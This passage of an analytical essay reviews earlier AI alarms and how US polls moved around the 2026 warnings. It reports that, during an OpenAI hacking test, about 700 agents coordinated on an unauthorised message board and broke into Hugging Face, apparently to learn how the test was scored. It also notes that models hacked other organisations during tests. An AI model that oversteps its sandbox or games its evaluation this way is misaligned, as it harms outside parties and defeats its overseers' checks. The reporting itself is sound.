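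Being sincere is not the same as being right, though, and large companies employ many people. Suppose a company has 3,000 employees, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming so convinced of a danger that does not exist that they resign in public. The chance that at least one of them does so is:

1 − 0.999^3000 ≈ 95%

Outsiders could then learn very little about the danger from one resignation, however honest the person was. Several resignations would be stronger evidence, provided the people had reached their conclusions independently.

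A resignation is also more informative when the person can reveal something outsiders did not know. Ball complained that when CNN asked Coxon how AI might cause extinction, Coxon pointed to an already reported hacking incident at another company. Ball was also unimpressed when Evan Hubinger, a researcher still at Anthropic, put the risk at 10% or more within a decade, and he criticised journalists for not asking how Hubinger had reached that estimate. An estimate can be worth hearing even if it doesn't come from a formula, but without the reasoning behind it, listeners can judge only the person who gave it.

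## What became of the earlier alarms about AI?

AI already has its own list of supposed false alarms, and critics bring it up whenever somebody issues a new warning. Most of these alarms came without a date or a probability, and people who retold them later often made them sound more definite than they were. Some also contained several claims that turned out differently:

| Claim | Date given | How it stood in December 2026 |
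|---|---|---|
| People could misuse the language model GPT-2 to mass-produce fake text (2019) | None | Early: the misuse came with later models |
| AI will read scans better than radiologists (2016) | 2021, or perhaps 2026 | Early, and close to right for some scans |
| Hospitals should stop training radiologists (2016) | Immediately | Wrong |
| AI could wipe out half of entry-level office jobs (2025) | About 2030 | Not yet testable |
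| AI labs should pause for six months (2023) | Immediately | A request, which no leading lab granted |
| The risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority (2023) | None | Not yet testable |
| AI fakes could swing elections (2023 and 2024) | 2024 | Wrong, as far as anyone can tell |
| AI could become good at persuading people one to one (2023) | None | Right |
| AI progress has stalled (2025) | 2025 | Wrong |

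None of these alarms is a clear case of people averting a danger, as programmers did by fixing some of the Y2K faults. GPT-2 and the 2024 elections come closest, because people took precautions in both cases and little harm followed.

### The model that was "too dangerous to release"

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could write a page or more of fairly coherent text, but released only a much smaller version. It explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that people might use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or automate spam and phishing. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model, and hoped mainly to give people time to discuss the implications of such systems.

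The words "too dangerous to release" do not appear in that announcement, but seven years later The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* put them in quotation marks as OpenAI's own judgment.

OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August, and the full model in November. Researchers at Cornell University found that 72% of people in one group judged its news articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, although a person had picked out some of the better GPT-2 samples. When OpenAI released the full model, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

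The delay probably did little to prevent misuse. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, so anyone determined to have such a model could have built one. Users had to wait only a few months for one model, but even a small precaution has little value if it prevents almost no misuse. Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, said at the time that the staged release was not particularly useful in itself but might set a precedent.

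OpenAI expected the risk to grow as generated text became more reliable, and it did. In May 2024 the company said it had shut down five covert influence operations that were using its models, though the models did not seem to have helped any of them gain much of an audience. The misuse OpenAI warned about in 2019 did happen, but later, and there is still little sign of the large effects people feared.

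In 2026, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus used GPT-2 to cast doubt on a new warning. In April, the AI company Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually skilled at hacking, and in June it released a model of the same class to the public with added safeguards. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus called this "Scare, hype, release" and pointed out that several people who signed the GPT-2 announcement now run Anthropic.

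Some of the same people were involved in both warnings, but the evidence was very different. In 2019 OpenAI had samples of fluent text and a list of things that might go wrong, while Anthropic later had working attacks. In a test on flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview produced a working attack 181 times, whereas Anthropic's previous model had done so twice in several hundred attempts. The release two months later included safeguards, so it cannot show what would have happened without them, though Marcus treats it as proof that the danger was never serious.

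### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years. According to The New Republic, he then added, "It might be 10 years".

Critics often leave out the last part. The entry *Geoffrey Hinton* in Boys Who Cried AI, an online archive of failed predictions, omits it and lists the predicted date as 2021. Hinton also left it out in a 2026 interview with Big Technology, *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists*. He recalled predicting that radiologists would not be reading scans at all after about five years, which is a stronger claim than the one he made.

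The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, separates Hinton's prediction about what AI would be able to do from his advice about training. The advice was bad. The number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*. Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, and hospitals still cannot find enough radiologists. If medical schools had followed Hinton's advice, patients would now be waiting much longer for results.

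The prediction held up better. In September 2026 the journal Science published a study of RADAR, a system that looks for 146 conditions in abdominal CT scans. Researchers gave the same 300 patients' scans to RADAR and to 26 radiologists, 11 of them senior. RADAR outperformed 23 of the radiologists on average, and the other three, all senior, slightly outperformed it, according to 澎湃新闻's *首个专家级通用医疗影像AI登上《科学》* (2026), a Chinese news report. In ordinary practice, radiologists would also have known the patients' symptoms and medical histories, which could have changed the result.

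General-purpose models are further behind on difficult cases. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes a test of 16 models on 200 cases, which rewarded confident correct answers and penalised confident mistakes. Radiologists scored 989 out of 2,000 and the best model scored 758, though the best model nearly matched the radiologists on accuracy alone. In the first version of the test, no more than a year earlier, radiologists were right 83% of the time and the best model about 30%.

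Ten years after Hinton spoke, AI reads some scans about as well as specialists do, but he was wrong about what this would do to their jobs. He now explains that cheaper readings lead doctors to order more scans, and that he had based his idea of the profession on a former student who disliked people and only interpreted images. Gans cites an estimate that diagnosis takes up only about a third of a radiologist's time.

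The RADAR study gives an idea of how much this matters. With the system's help, radiologists read each scan 30.7% faster. If reading takes a third of their time, that frees about 10% of the working week:

0.307 × 1/3 ≈ 0.10

A modest rise in the number of scans could easily use that up. The law also protects the job, since Medicare and Medicaid, the main American public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading.

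Hinton still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually. In Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), he said his timing was off by about a factor of three, which would move his predicted date to around 2031. He does not know whether there will be fewer radiologists by then.

*The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (Bolt, 2026) uses Hinton's mistake to argue against "AI doomerism" in general. It's fair to remember that Hinton called his prediction "completely obvious" when he knew little about the job in question. But the mistake was about how hospitals employ doctors, and the control of advanced AI is much closer to his expertise.

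### Do the radiologists show that other jobs are safe?

Gans argues that radiologists are like a canary in a coal mine. Their work seemed unusually easy for AI to take over, so the fact that they still have jobs should make us more confident that other workers will keep theirs. But the comparison holds only for workers in a similar position, and many have no law reserving their work for people and no growing demand for it. Hinton gives the example of call centres, where customers will not make many more complaints just because complaints have become cheaper to answer.

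Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned more broadly in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. He has since said that AI may also expand some kinds of work. The five years run until 2030, so it is too early to call his warning a false alarm.

The latest figures are worrying but inconclusive. A report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, described in Axios's "1m+ missing jobs" (November 2026), found that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the gap to reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and name AI as a possible cause.

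About 800,000 of the 1.5 million missing jobs are ones that would have been added above the April 2023 level if the trend had continued, so the total depends heavily on how one draws the trend. The decline began only five months after ChatGPT appeared, when AI could do little office work unaided. Higher interest rates and over-hiring during the pandemic probably explain some of the early decline.

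If AI is the cause, though, people could easily miss its effect, because the news covers layoffs but not jobs that companies decide not to advertise. Patrick O'Donnell and Mike Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, suspect that AI is taking over the routine work on which beginners used to learn. Both run training programmes for young workers, so they have a stake in this explanation, and they offer no figures to support it. Still, it fits a shortfall in hiring better than the usual picture of mass redundancies does.

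### The letters of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on threats to human survival, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The open letter asked AI labs for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. In *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute said it did not want to stop AI research in general or have existing products withdrawn.

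The signatories warned of serious threats to society and an "out-of-control race" between labs, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023). They did not predict a disaster by any particular date. No leading lab paused, and companies have since trained far more powerful systems without a catastrophe. Anyone who remembers the letter as a forecast of imminent doom will therefore think it was wrong.

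But the signatories were asking for time to prepare, and nobody can know what labs would have done with it. They also wrote that not even the creators of these systems could reliably control them. That claim looks better supported now than it did in 2023. ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in July 2026 that their models had hacked into other organisations during tests.

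The extinction statement followed on 30 May 2023. Its single sentence calls for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind among its signatories.

In the Pull The Plug article on criti-hype, Ioan Marc Jones complains that people in the industry have been calling unimaginable risks "imminent" for years and that none of this has happened. Those words link to a news story about the extinction statement, which gives no date or probability for extinction. People can sincerely consider preventing nuclear war a global priority without expecting one soon.

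The same vagueness protects the signatories, because no event short of extinction could prove them right and no quiet year could prove them wrong. Individual estimates are a little easier to test. In July 2025 Hinton put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at about 20% within 20 years, although he described such numbers as "just gut feelings". If that risk were spread evenly, the chance of reaching December 2026 without a catastrophe would be:

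0.8^(1.4/20) ≈ 98%

Those 17 quiet months therefore hardly count against Hinton's estimate.

### The elections of 2024

More than sixty countries held national elections in 2024, the first big election year since AI had made convincing fakes cheap to produce. In January, the World Economic Forum published a survey in which experts ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk over the next two years. Most people who raised the alarm said that AI fakes could swing an election, without estimating how likely that was.

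Fakes did appear. That same month thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a phone call in which an AI imitation of President Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. Officials quickly exposed the call, and Biden won.

By the end of 2024 there was no good evidence that AI fakes had changed a national result. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the election, political and social misinformation that its fact-checkers rated during major elections. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 known cases in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (December 2024) and found that in half of them nobody had meant to deceive voters. Most of the others would have been cheap to make without AI, by hiring an actor or mislabelling an old photograph. Kapoor and Narayanan think misinformation depends more on people's demand for it than on how easily someone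 can produce it.

Precautions may have helped a little. American regulators banned AI voices in unsolicited automated calls in February 2024, and large technology companies promised to label or detect fakes. But people who wanted to deceive voters could still have made fakes with free, widely available software, so these measures would probably not have been enough if fakes had been as powerful as many feared. Fakes may still have moved some votes without anyone noticing, since nobody can tell why a particular voter chose a candidate.

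Another worry was about persuasion rather than forgery. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the US Senate in May 2023 that one of his greatest concerns was AI's ability to manipulate people through one-to-one conversation. Later research has supported the claim that AI has this ability. "AI systems out-persuade expert humans" (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

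Using that ability on a whole electorate is harder. In an experiment with 3,160 people, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla had a chatbot covertly argue against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up ("Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views", November 2026). Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21.

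The most effective method therefore needs people to sit through an argument they know is meant to persuade them, and many voters would close the window. The covert method avoids this problem, but its effect is small. A small effect can still matter in a close election, such as Wisconsin in 2024, which Donald Trump won by less than one point. But the experiment measured opinions about a policy, and votes are much harder to change. To reproduce even this effect across a country, someone would also have to control a chatbot that most voters used.

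### The stall that was not a stall

People can also be too quick to conclude that a danger has receded. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 after more than two years of anticipation, and many users were disappointed. Part of their disappointment was with its cold manner, which had nothing to do with its abilities, and OpenAI brought back an older model, GPT-4o, to satisfy them. Altman admitted that the company had botched the launch (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*).

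Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* blamed the name as well. People expected a "GPT-5" to be as large an advance as GPT-4 had been, but OpenAI had already released some of the improvements in a model called o3. If it had named o3 "GPT-5", the same progress might have impressed people. Instead, people came to see a slowdown in AI as inevitable, and Transformer feared that policymakers would see less need to prepare for more powerful systems.

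Two days after the launch, David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, declared that "Doomer narratives were wrong". He still saw "strong improvement", according to Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025), which reprinted the post. He argued that leading models had similar abilities and kept overtaking one another, whereas the people he was criticising had expected one model to improve itself and leave the rest behind. He also acknowledged that this could change, as Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) noted. Close competition was decent evidence that no company had taken a clear lead by August 2025, but weak evidence of how fast they were all improving.

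METR had a more direct measure. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes those people, at which the model succeeds half the time. A two-hour horizon means that the model has an even chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person two hours, though the model itself may finish in minutes.

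The best horizon was about one hour in March 2025, and METR put GPT-5's at a little over two. Before then, METR had estimated that horizons were doubling about every seven months. Here is what different views in August 2025 would have implied for November 2026, about 15 months later:

| Assumption in August 2025 | Implied horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Progress has stalled | About 2 hours |
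| Horizons double every seven months | About 10 hours |
| What METR found | Up to 27 hours |

METR (November 2026) used new and harder tasks to obtain the last figure, so the comparison is not exact. The tasks also have answers that a computer or a person can check, and AI may be improving more slowly at work that is harder to assess. Still, the difference between 2 and 27 hours is far too large for these limitations to explain.

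The belief that AI had stalled was mistaken even on the evidence available at the time. METR published GPT-5's time horizon when the model came out, and it was roughly twice that of the best model five months earlier. People who concluded that AI had stalled were relying on how the launch had felt rather than on this measurement.

### Have failed alarms made people harder to warn?

Several commentators think earlier alarms have made people less likely to believe new ones. Jones writes that citizens "no longer know what to believe". Mathew Ingram, in *Anthropic's new Mythos model*, likens AI companies, as sceptics see them, to a boy who cries wolf while selling shares in "Wolf Inc." These are reasonable guesses about how people might react, but they are not measurements. Jones cites no survey in which people say they have stopped believing warnings, and the article's only opinion figure, 89%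 public support for regulating AI, hardly suggests indifference.

There is somewhat better evidence that people believed an alarm when it was new. A trainee radiologist wrote in The New Republic that Hinton's words had influenced people and that the late 2010s were full of articles announcing the end of the profession. But American training programmes did not follow his advice, and offered a record 1,208 places in 2025. This does not show whether doctors who remember the episode now take Hinton less seriously when he talks about extinction.

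Researchers could test this with an experiment like the British one on climate forecasts. They could tell half the participants about the earlier alarms over radiologists or GPT-2, then show everyone the same new warning and compare how much each group believed it. They could also survey the same people before and after a prediction with a set date fails.

Marcus is a useful test of the commentators' theory because he has mocked Anthropic's warnings as a sales technique but also signed the pause letter in 2023, as The Decoder reported at the time. He seems to distrust the companies, and he could do so without thinking that AI was safe.

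## How did the public respond to the AI warnings of 2026?

The AI warnings of 2026 were harder to dismiss than many earlier ones, which were predictions with little evidence behind them. A company held back a model because it was so good at hacking, a large group of AI agents broke into another company's systems, and a researcher left a leading lab to say that AI could kill everyone. American pollsters had been asking some of the same questions about AI for years, so we can check whether people's beliefs changed.

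### A model, a break-in and a resignation

In April Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview so that selected organisations could secure their software before attackers had a similar model. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in "Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?" (June 2026) and found some support both for Anthropic's alarm and for sceptics such as Gary Marcus. Mythos was much better than earlier models at turning software flaws into working attacks, and Epoch AI put it about seven months ahead of the trend. It was less clear that Mythos gave much practical help in finding flaws.

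If the earlier trend had continued, a model this good at exploiting flaws would have appeared in about November 2026. Mythos was seven months ahead of that trend, which is a big jump for one model but little time for everyone who runs old software to secure it. Holding Mythos back could probably have given defenders a few extra months at most, though that may still have been worthwhile.

The break-in came in July, during a test of how well OpenAI's agents could hack. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but according to METR's "Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration..." (August 2026), about 1,200 of them communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test, not to steal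 the answers. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot", meaning a limited incident that could alert people to a greater danger before it arrives. Worried readers of METR's findings will notice that hundreds of agents attacked a company outside the test, while relaxed readers will notice that the agents were only trying to do well on the test.

On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), personally estimated the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Hubinger also judged current models to be low-risk, so most of the estimated risk must come from models that do not exist yet, rather than being spread evenly at about 1% a year. If people behave as they did in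 the whispering-game experiments, those who repeat the estimate will often omit the judgment that current models are low-risk.

The Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 extinction statement, reported in "AISN #81" (September 2026) that public attention to AI risk surged. If people responded mainly to new evidence, Coxon's resignation would be an unlikely cause, since the hacking incident Coxon cited was already public. But Kasperson and colleagues listed resignations on grounds of conscience among events with a high "signal value" in 1988. The resignation also gave journalists a person to interview, whereas the hacking incident involved 700 software agents. This part of the public response fits social amplification well.

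Nobody can say how much of the attention was due to Coxon, because the resignation was not the only AI news that month. OpenAI published its solution to a Millennium Prize problem on the day of the resignation. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), an Associated Press report, said that even the heads of some leading AI companies were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up.

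### Polls that cannot be compared

The wording of a question about AI and extinction makes an enormous difference to the answers. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll for the magazine The Argument that asked registered voters whether extinction was likely. YouGov (2026) asked people how concerned they were about it. For Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), interviewers asked about concern that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival", and The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) covered another poll about the size of the risk. In order of date, the results look like this:

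| Date | What people agreed with | Share |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | AI is likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
| 31 March to 2 April 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 45% |
| 29 May to 3 June 2026 | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| Reported 16 September 2026 | There is a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | About two thirds |
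| Published 30 September 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

Differences in how the questions were worded probably explain most of the apparent halving of fear by June and its near tripling by September. Being "somewhat concerned" that something "could potentially" happen takes much less conviction than calling it likely. The large number in September also doesn't prove that the three episodes persuaded anyone, because a majority already thought AI was likely to destroy humanity in the October result, before any of the episodes took place.

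Several well-publicised polls from September give a good picture of opinion that month but, without earlier answers to the same questions, cannot show whether it had changed. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, found that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it, and that most worried about models acting on their own to harm people. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults conducted on 24–28 September by the AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly.

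In a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*, a commenter objects that YouGov's repeated question about how "concerned" people are is ambiguous. One person may answer according to how probable extinction seems, while another may think it very improbable but say "very concerned" because it would be so terrible. A change in the answers is still informative if people interpret the question in much the same way each time.

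### What changed, and when

Some pollsters have repeated the same questions over time. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked since 2021 whether the growing use of AI makes people more excited or more concerned. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the March counterpart to the September poll, compares answers with those from a year earlier. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) describes yearly surveys with Bentley University. For *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed mostly the same people in spring and summer. YouGov first asked its extinction question in 2023, of 20,810 adults, and YouGov (2023) and YouGov (2025) give later results.

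| Question | Earlier results | Latest result |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) | 46% in April 2023; 43% on 20 November 2023; 37% in March 2025; 43% on 27–30 June 2025 | 45% on 31 March to 2 April 2026 |
| AI's effects on society will be negative (YouGov) | 34% in December 2024; 40% in March 2025; 47% on 27–30 June 2025 | 46% on 31 March to 2 April 2026 |
| More concerned than excited (Pew Research Center) | 38% on 12–18 December 2022; 52% on 31 July to 6 August 2023; 50% on 9–15 June 2025 | 52% on 22–28 June 2026 |
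| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 44% in April 2025; 55% on 19–23 March 2026 | 53%, published 30 September 2026 |
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | 40% in 2023; 31% in 2025 | 39% in 2026, published by late July |
| AI's impact on the US will be negative (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 41.9% on 17 February to 20 March 2026 | 39.5% on 16 June to 19 July 2026 |

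Americans' views of AI became more negative, but mostly before the warnings of 2026. Pew found a 14-point jump in the first half of 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared, and almost no change since. Negative answers to YouGov's question about society rose by 13 points in the first half of 2025 and then levelled off. Quinnipiac's 11-point rise was complete by March 2026, weeks before most people could have heard of Mythos.

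Quinnipiac provides the only comparison that spans all three episodes. The share expecting more harm than good fell by two points between March and September. The March poll had a margin of error of 3.3 points, and for two polls of that size the margin on the difference is:

√(3.3² + 3.3²) ≈ 4.7 points

The true figure could therefore have risen by two or three points without the polls showing it, but a large rise is very unlikely. However, the question was about daily life, so someone could become much more worried about extinction and still expect AI to remain useful for recipes and homework.

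Annenberg's surveys are a better test of Mythos alone. The announcement of Mythos and the public release of Fable 5 both fell between the two waves. The share of people expecting AI to harm the country fell by 2.4 points, with a confidence interval from a fall of 7.2 to a rise of 2.4. The share who had heard at least a moderate amount about AI went from 78% to 76%. Individuals did change their answers, since the correlation between a person's view of AI's impact in the two waves was only 0.64, but the changes went in both directions and roughly cancelled out. The framework has no good term for this result. People may have heard about Mythos and found that it confirmed what they already thought, so the result is not clearly attenuation.

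The trend in the Bentley-Gallup results depends on the starting year. The share of people who think AI does more harm than good rose by eight points from 2025 to 2026, but it was no higher than in 2023. Semafor accurately reported the results on 29 July as a turn against AI after two years of improving attitudes, though a reader might not guess that opinion had only returned to its 2023 level. Among people aged 18 to 29, however, the share rose from 30% in 2023 to 47% in 2026.

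Feelings about AI seem to have become stronger even where beliefs have not changed much. In Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026), 30% of Americans said in August that they were angry about AI, up from 19% in late 2024. Half said they were worried, as did 48% of daily AI users. People are usually angry at someone, and the leaders of AI companies are an obvious target. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% had little or no trust in them. That makes it hard to predict how people will take a warning from one of those leaders, since they could hear it as a confession or a sales pitch.

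Attention rose in September, at least among journalists and pollsters, but there is little sign that belief in general harm from AI rose with it. CBS, YouGov, AP-NORC and Quinnipiac all published or conducted national polls on AI in the second half of the month. In Britain, YouGov published *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* after a week of warnings. Each new poll also gave newspapers another story about public fear, which may have convinced some readers that everyone else had recently become alarmed.

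### Why liberals changed more than conservatives

A steady national average can hide a large change within one group. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals were concerned in 2023 that AI would cause the end of humanity, compared with 45% of conservatives. By 2026 the figure for liberals was 61%, while for conservatives it was 44%. If liberals are about a quarter of American adults, and nobody else changed their minds, the national figure would rise by only:

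0.25 × 19 points ≈ 5 points

YouGov's usual samples of about 1,100 people could easily miss a rise of that size.

Other polls from the autumn show the same partisan divide. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on interviews from 18 to 21 September, found that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast.

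Liberals and conservatives were about equally worried in 2023 and lived through the same events, so nothing in either outlook makes people fear AI more. A plausible explanation for the later gap is that people took cues from politicians. President Trump opposed slowing AI down because he feared that China would gain an advantage, and Republicans in the AP-NORC poll were more likely than Democrats to think competing with other countries very important. Liberals who already distrusted Trump would have reason to doubt his reassurance, while conservatives would have reason to accept it. The makeup of the liberal group may also have changed since 2023, if some people who disliked AI companies for other reasons began calling themselves liberal.

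This fits the idea that one risk signal can grow stronger in one audience and weaker in another. It is less clear that conservatives weakened the signal, since their concern hardly moved. They may have ignored evidence that should have worried them, or liberals may have reacted more to politics than to AI. The polls cannot show which group is closer to the truth, but liberals' concern moved by 19 points and conservatives' by one in response to the same evidence, so something besides the evidence is affecting at least one group.

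People agreed much more about what to do. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that the government should make keeping AI under human control a high priority, with little difference between the parties. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if these slowed development.

### Expecting extinction but voting on something else

In The Argument's poll of 3,008 registered voters, 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. Exactly a quarter of voters thought extinction likely and did not rank AI. That leaves about 2% who thought extinction likely and did rank it, so we can compare the two groups:

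people who thought extinction likely: 2 / 27 ≈ 7% ranked AI in their top two

everyone else: 4 / 73 ≈ 5% ranked AI in their top two

These estimates are rough because the published figures are rounded, but believing that AI would probably kill everyone seems to have made people hardly more likely to treat it as a priority. Belief was almost unrelated to salience, which is how much an issue holds people's attention and affects their votes.

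Psychologists often explain gaps like this with the "finite pool of worry", the idea that people can worry about only so much at once, so a new worry displaces an old one. Elke Weber applied it to climate change in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* (2006), citing research on Argentine farmers who worried less about the climate when they had more reason to worry about politics.

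COVID-19 provided a larger test, and the results did not quite match the theory. In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry and Finite Pool of Attention hypotheses* (2023), Sisco and colleagues found that people who worried more about the virus tended to worry more about other threats as well. Attention to climate change did shrink, as people talked and read less about it while the pandemic dominated the news. Bryce and colleagues found that COVID-19 similarly displaced newspaper stories about opioids. "Finite pool of attention" is therefore probably a better name, and it suits AI well, because a voter can still believe that AI may end humanity but not think of it when a pollster asks what matters most.

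Warnings about AI compete for public attention with other possible disasters, nearer harms from AI and unrelated news. When YouGov (2025) asked Americans on 14–16 August 2025 to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction, 55% picked nuclear war and 34% picked climate change. In YouGov's spring 2026 survey, 63% were very concerned about AI's role in deepfakes and 45% about job losses from AI, compared with 18% about AI ending the human race. On the day the Associated Press published its AI poll, news sites were also reporting explosions in the Saudi capital and a sharp rise in oil prices.

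A single poll can't prove that limited attention explains the gap, and other explanations are at least as plausible for some voters. Some of the 27% may have said "likely" without meaning anything that would affect their plans. Others may expect extinction, but not for a few centuries. It is also reasonable to spend little time on a danger you cannot affect. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, brought up the film *Terminator* but told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He said of AI in general, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it".

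Voters who wanted to act on their fear also had few ways to do so. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither party. A voter who fears extinction but expects neither candidate to help on AI might choose between them on another issue, such as grocery prices. But The Argument asked respondents which issues mattered, not which would decide their vote, so the lack of a trusted party cannot fully explain why they ranked AI low. If their answers are taken at face value, people who think extinction is likely but leave AI out of their top two issues are underreacting by their own estimate of the danger. This is the clearest case of social attenuation in the 2026 polls.

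Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, expects opinion to move quickly once the danger affects people's own lives, though he says anyone who claims to know the political consequences of AI is lying. He compares AI with abortion. Polls had long shown that ending *Roe v. Wade*, the Supreme Court decision protecting abortion rights, was unpopular, but not how much it would hurt Republicans once it happened. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries that only a crisis would make AI equally important to voters. The comparison is imperfect because everyone knew which party had wanted *Roe* overturned, whereas after an AI disaster voters would first have to agree on whom to blame.

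### Data centres on the ballot

On 3 November, Americans in ten states voted on local measures to restrict data centres, the large buildings full of computers that AI runs on. Political Wire's "Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure" (November 2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 such measures. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's "Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects" (November 2026).

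The evidence suggests that these votes were not mainly an expression of fear of advanced AI. Between Annenberg's two survey waves, opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 48.9% to 60.6%, while expectations of AI's effect on the country stayed about the same. Opposition rose by 12 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans, so the issue did not divide people the way extinction does. It also rose from 48% to 60% among people who used AI many times a month, so many Americans evidently like using AI but do not want data centres near their homes.

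Opponents of data centres mostly cite electricity bills, water use and air pollution. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 72% of opponents chose electricity costs as a reason, 64% water use and 41% noise. The poll listed only those three reasons, so respondents could not say that they opposed data centres out of fear of AI. But the local harms are enough to explain the result. They fall on a particular town while most of the benefits go elsewhere, and residents can act on their objections with a single vote. These voters may have overestimated or underestimated the harms, but their response is better treated as a separate dispute about the same industry than as an amplified version of the warnings about Mythos or extinction.

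### From the election to Congress

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in the same election. "The 2026 Midterms and AI" (November 2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, reports that candidates of both parties had campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills they blamed on data centres. AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures, according to Transformer's "What the blue tsunami means for AI policy" (November 2026). We would expect roughly that result if few voters considered AI one of the most important issues.

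Transformer also reported that campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly, while those favouring stricter safety rules did well. In a year when one party won so widely, a group's success may depend mostly on which candidates it happened to support. Members of Congress may still draw conclusions from these results.

Politicians had begun to respond before the election. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and pause development of advanced systems. On 29 September leading AI companies signed voluntary commitments with President Trump. By early December six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year (Reuters, "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor", December 2026). California sued OpenAI on 16 November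 over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable.

Transformer's "The strongest AI bills yet" (December 2026) compares three other proposals in Congress. All of them would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

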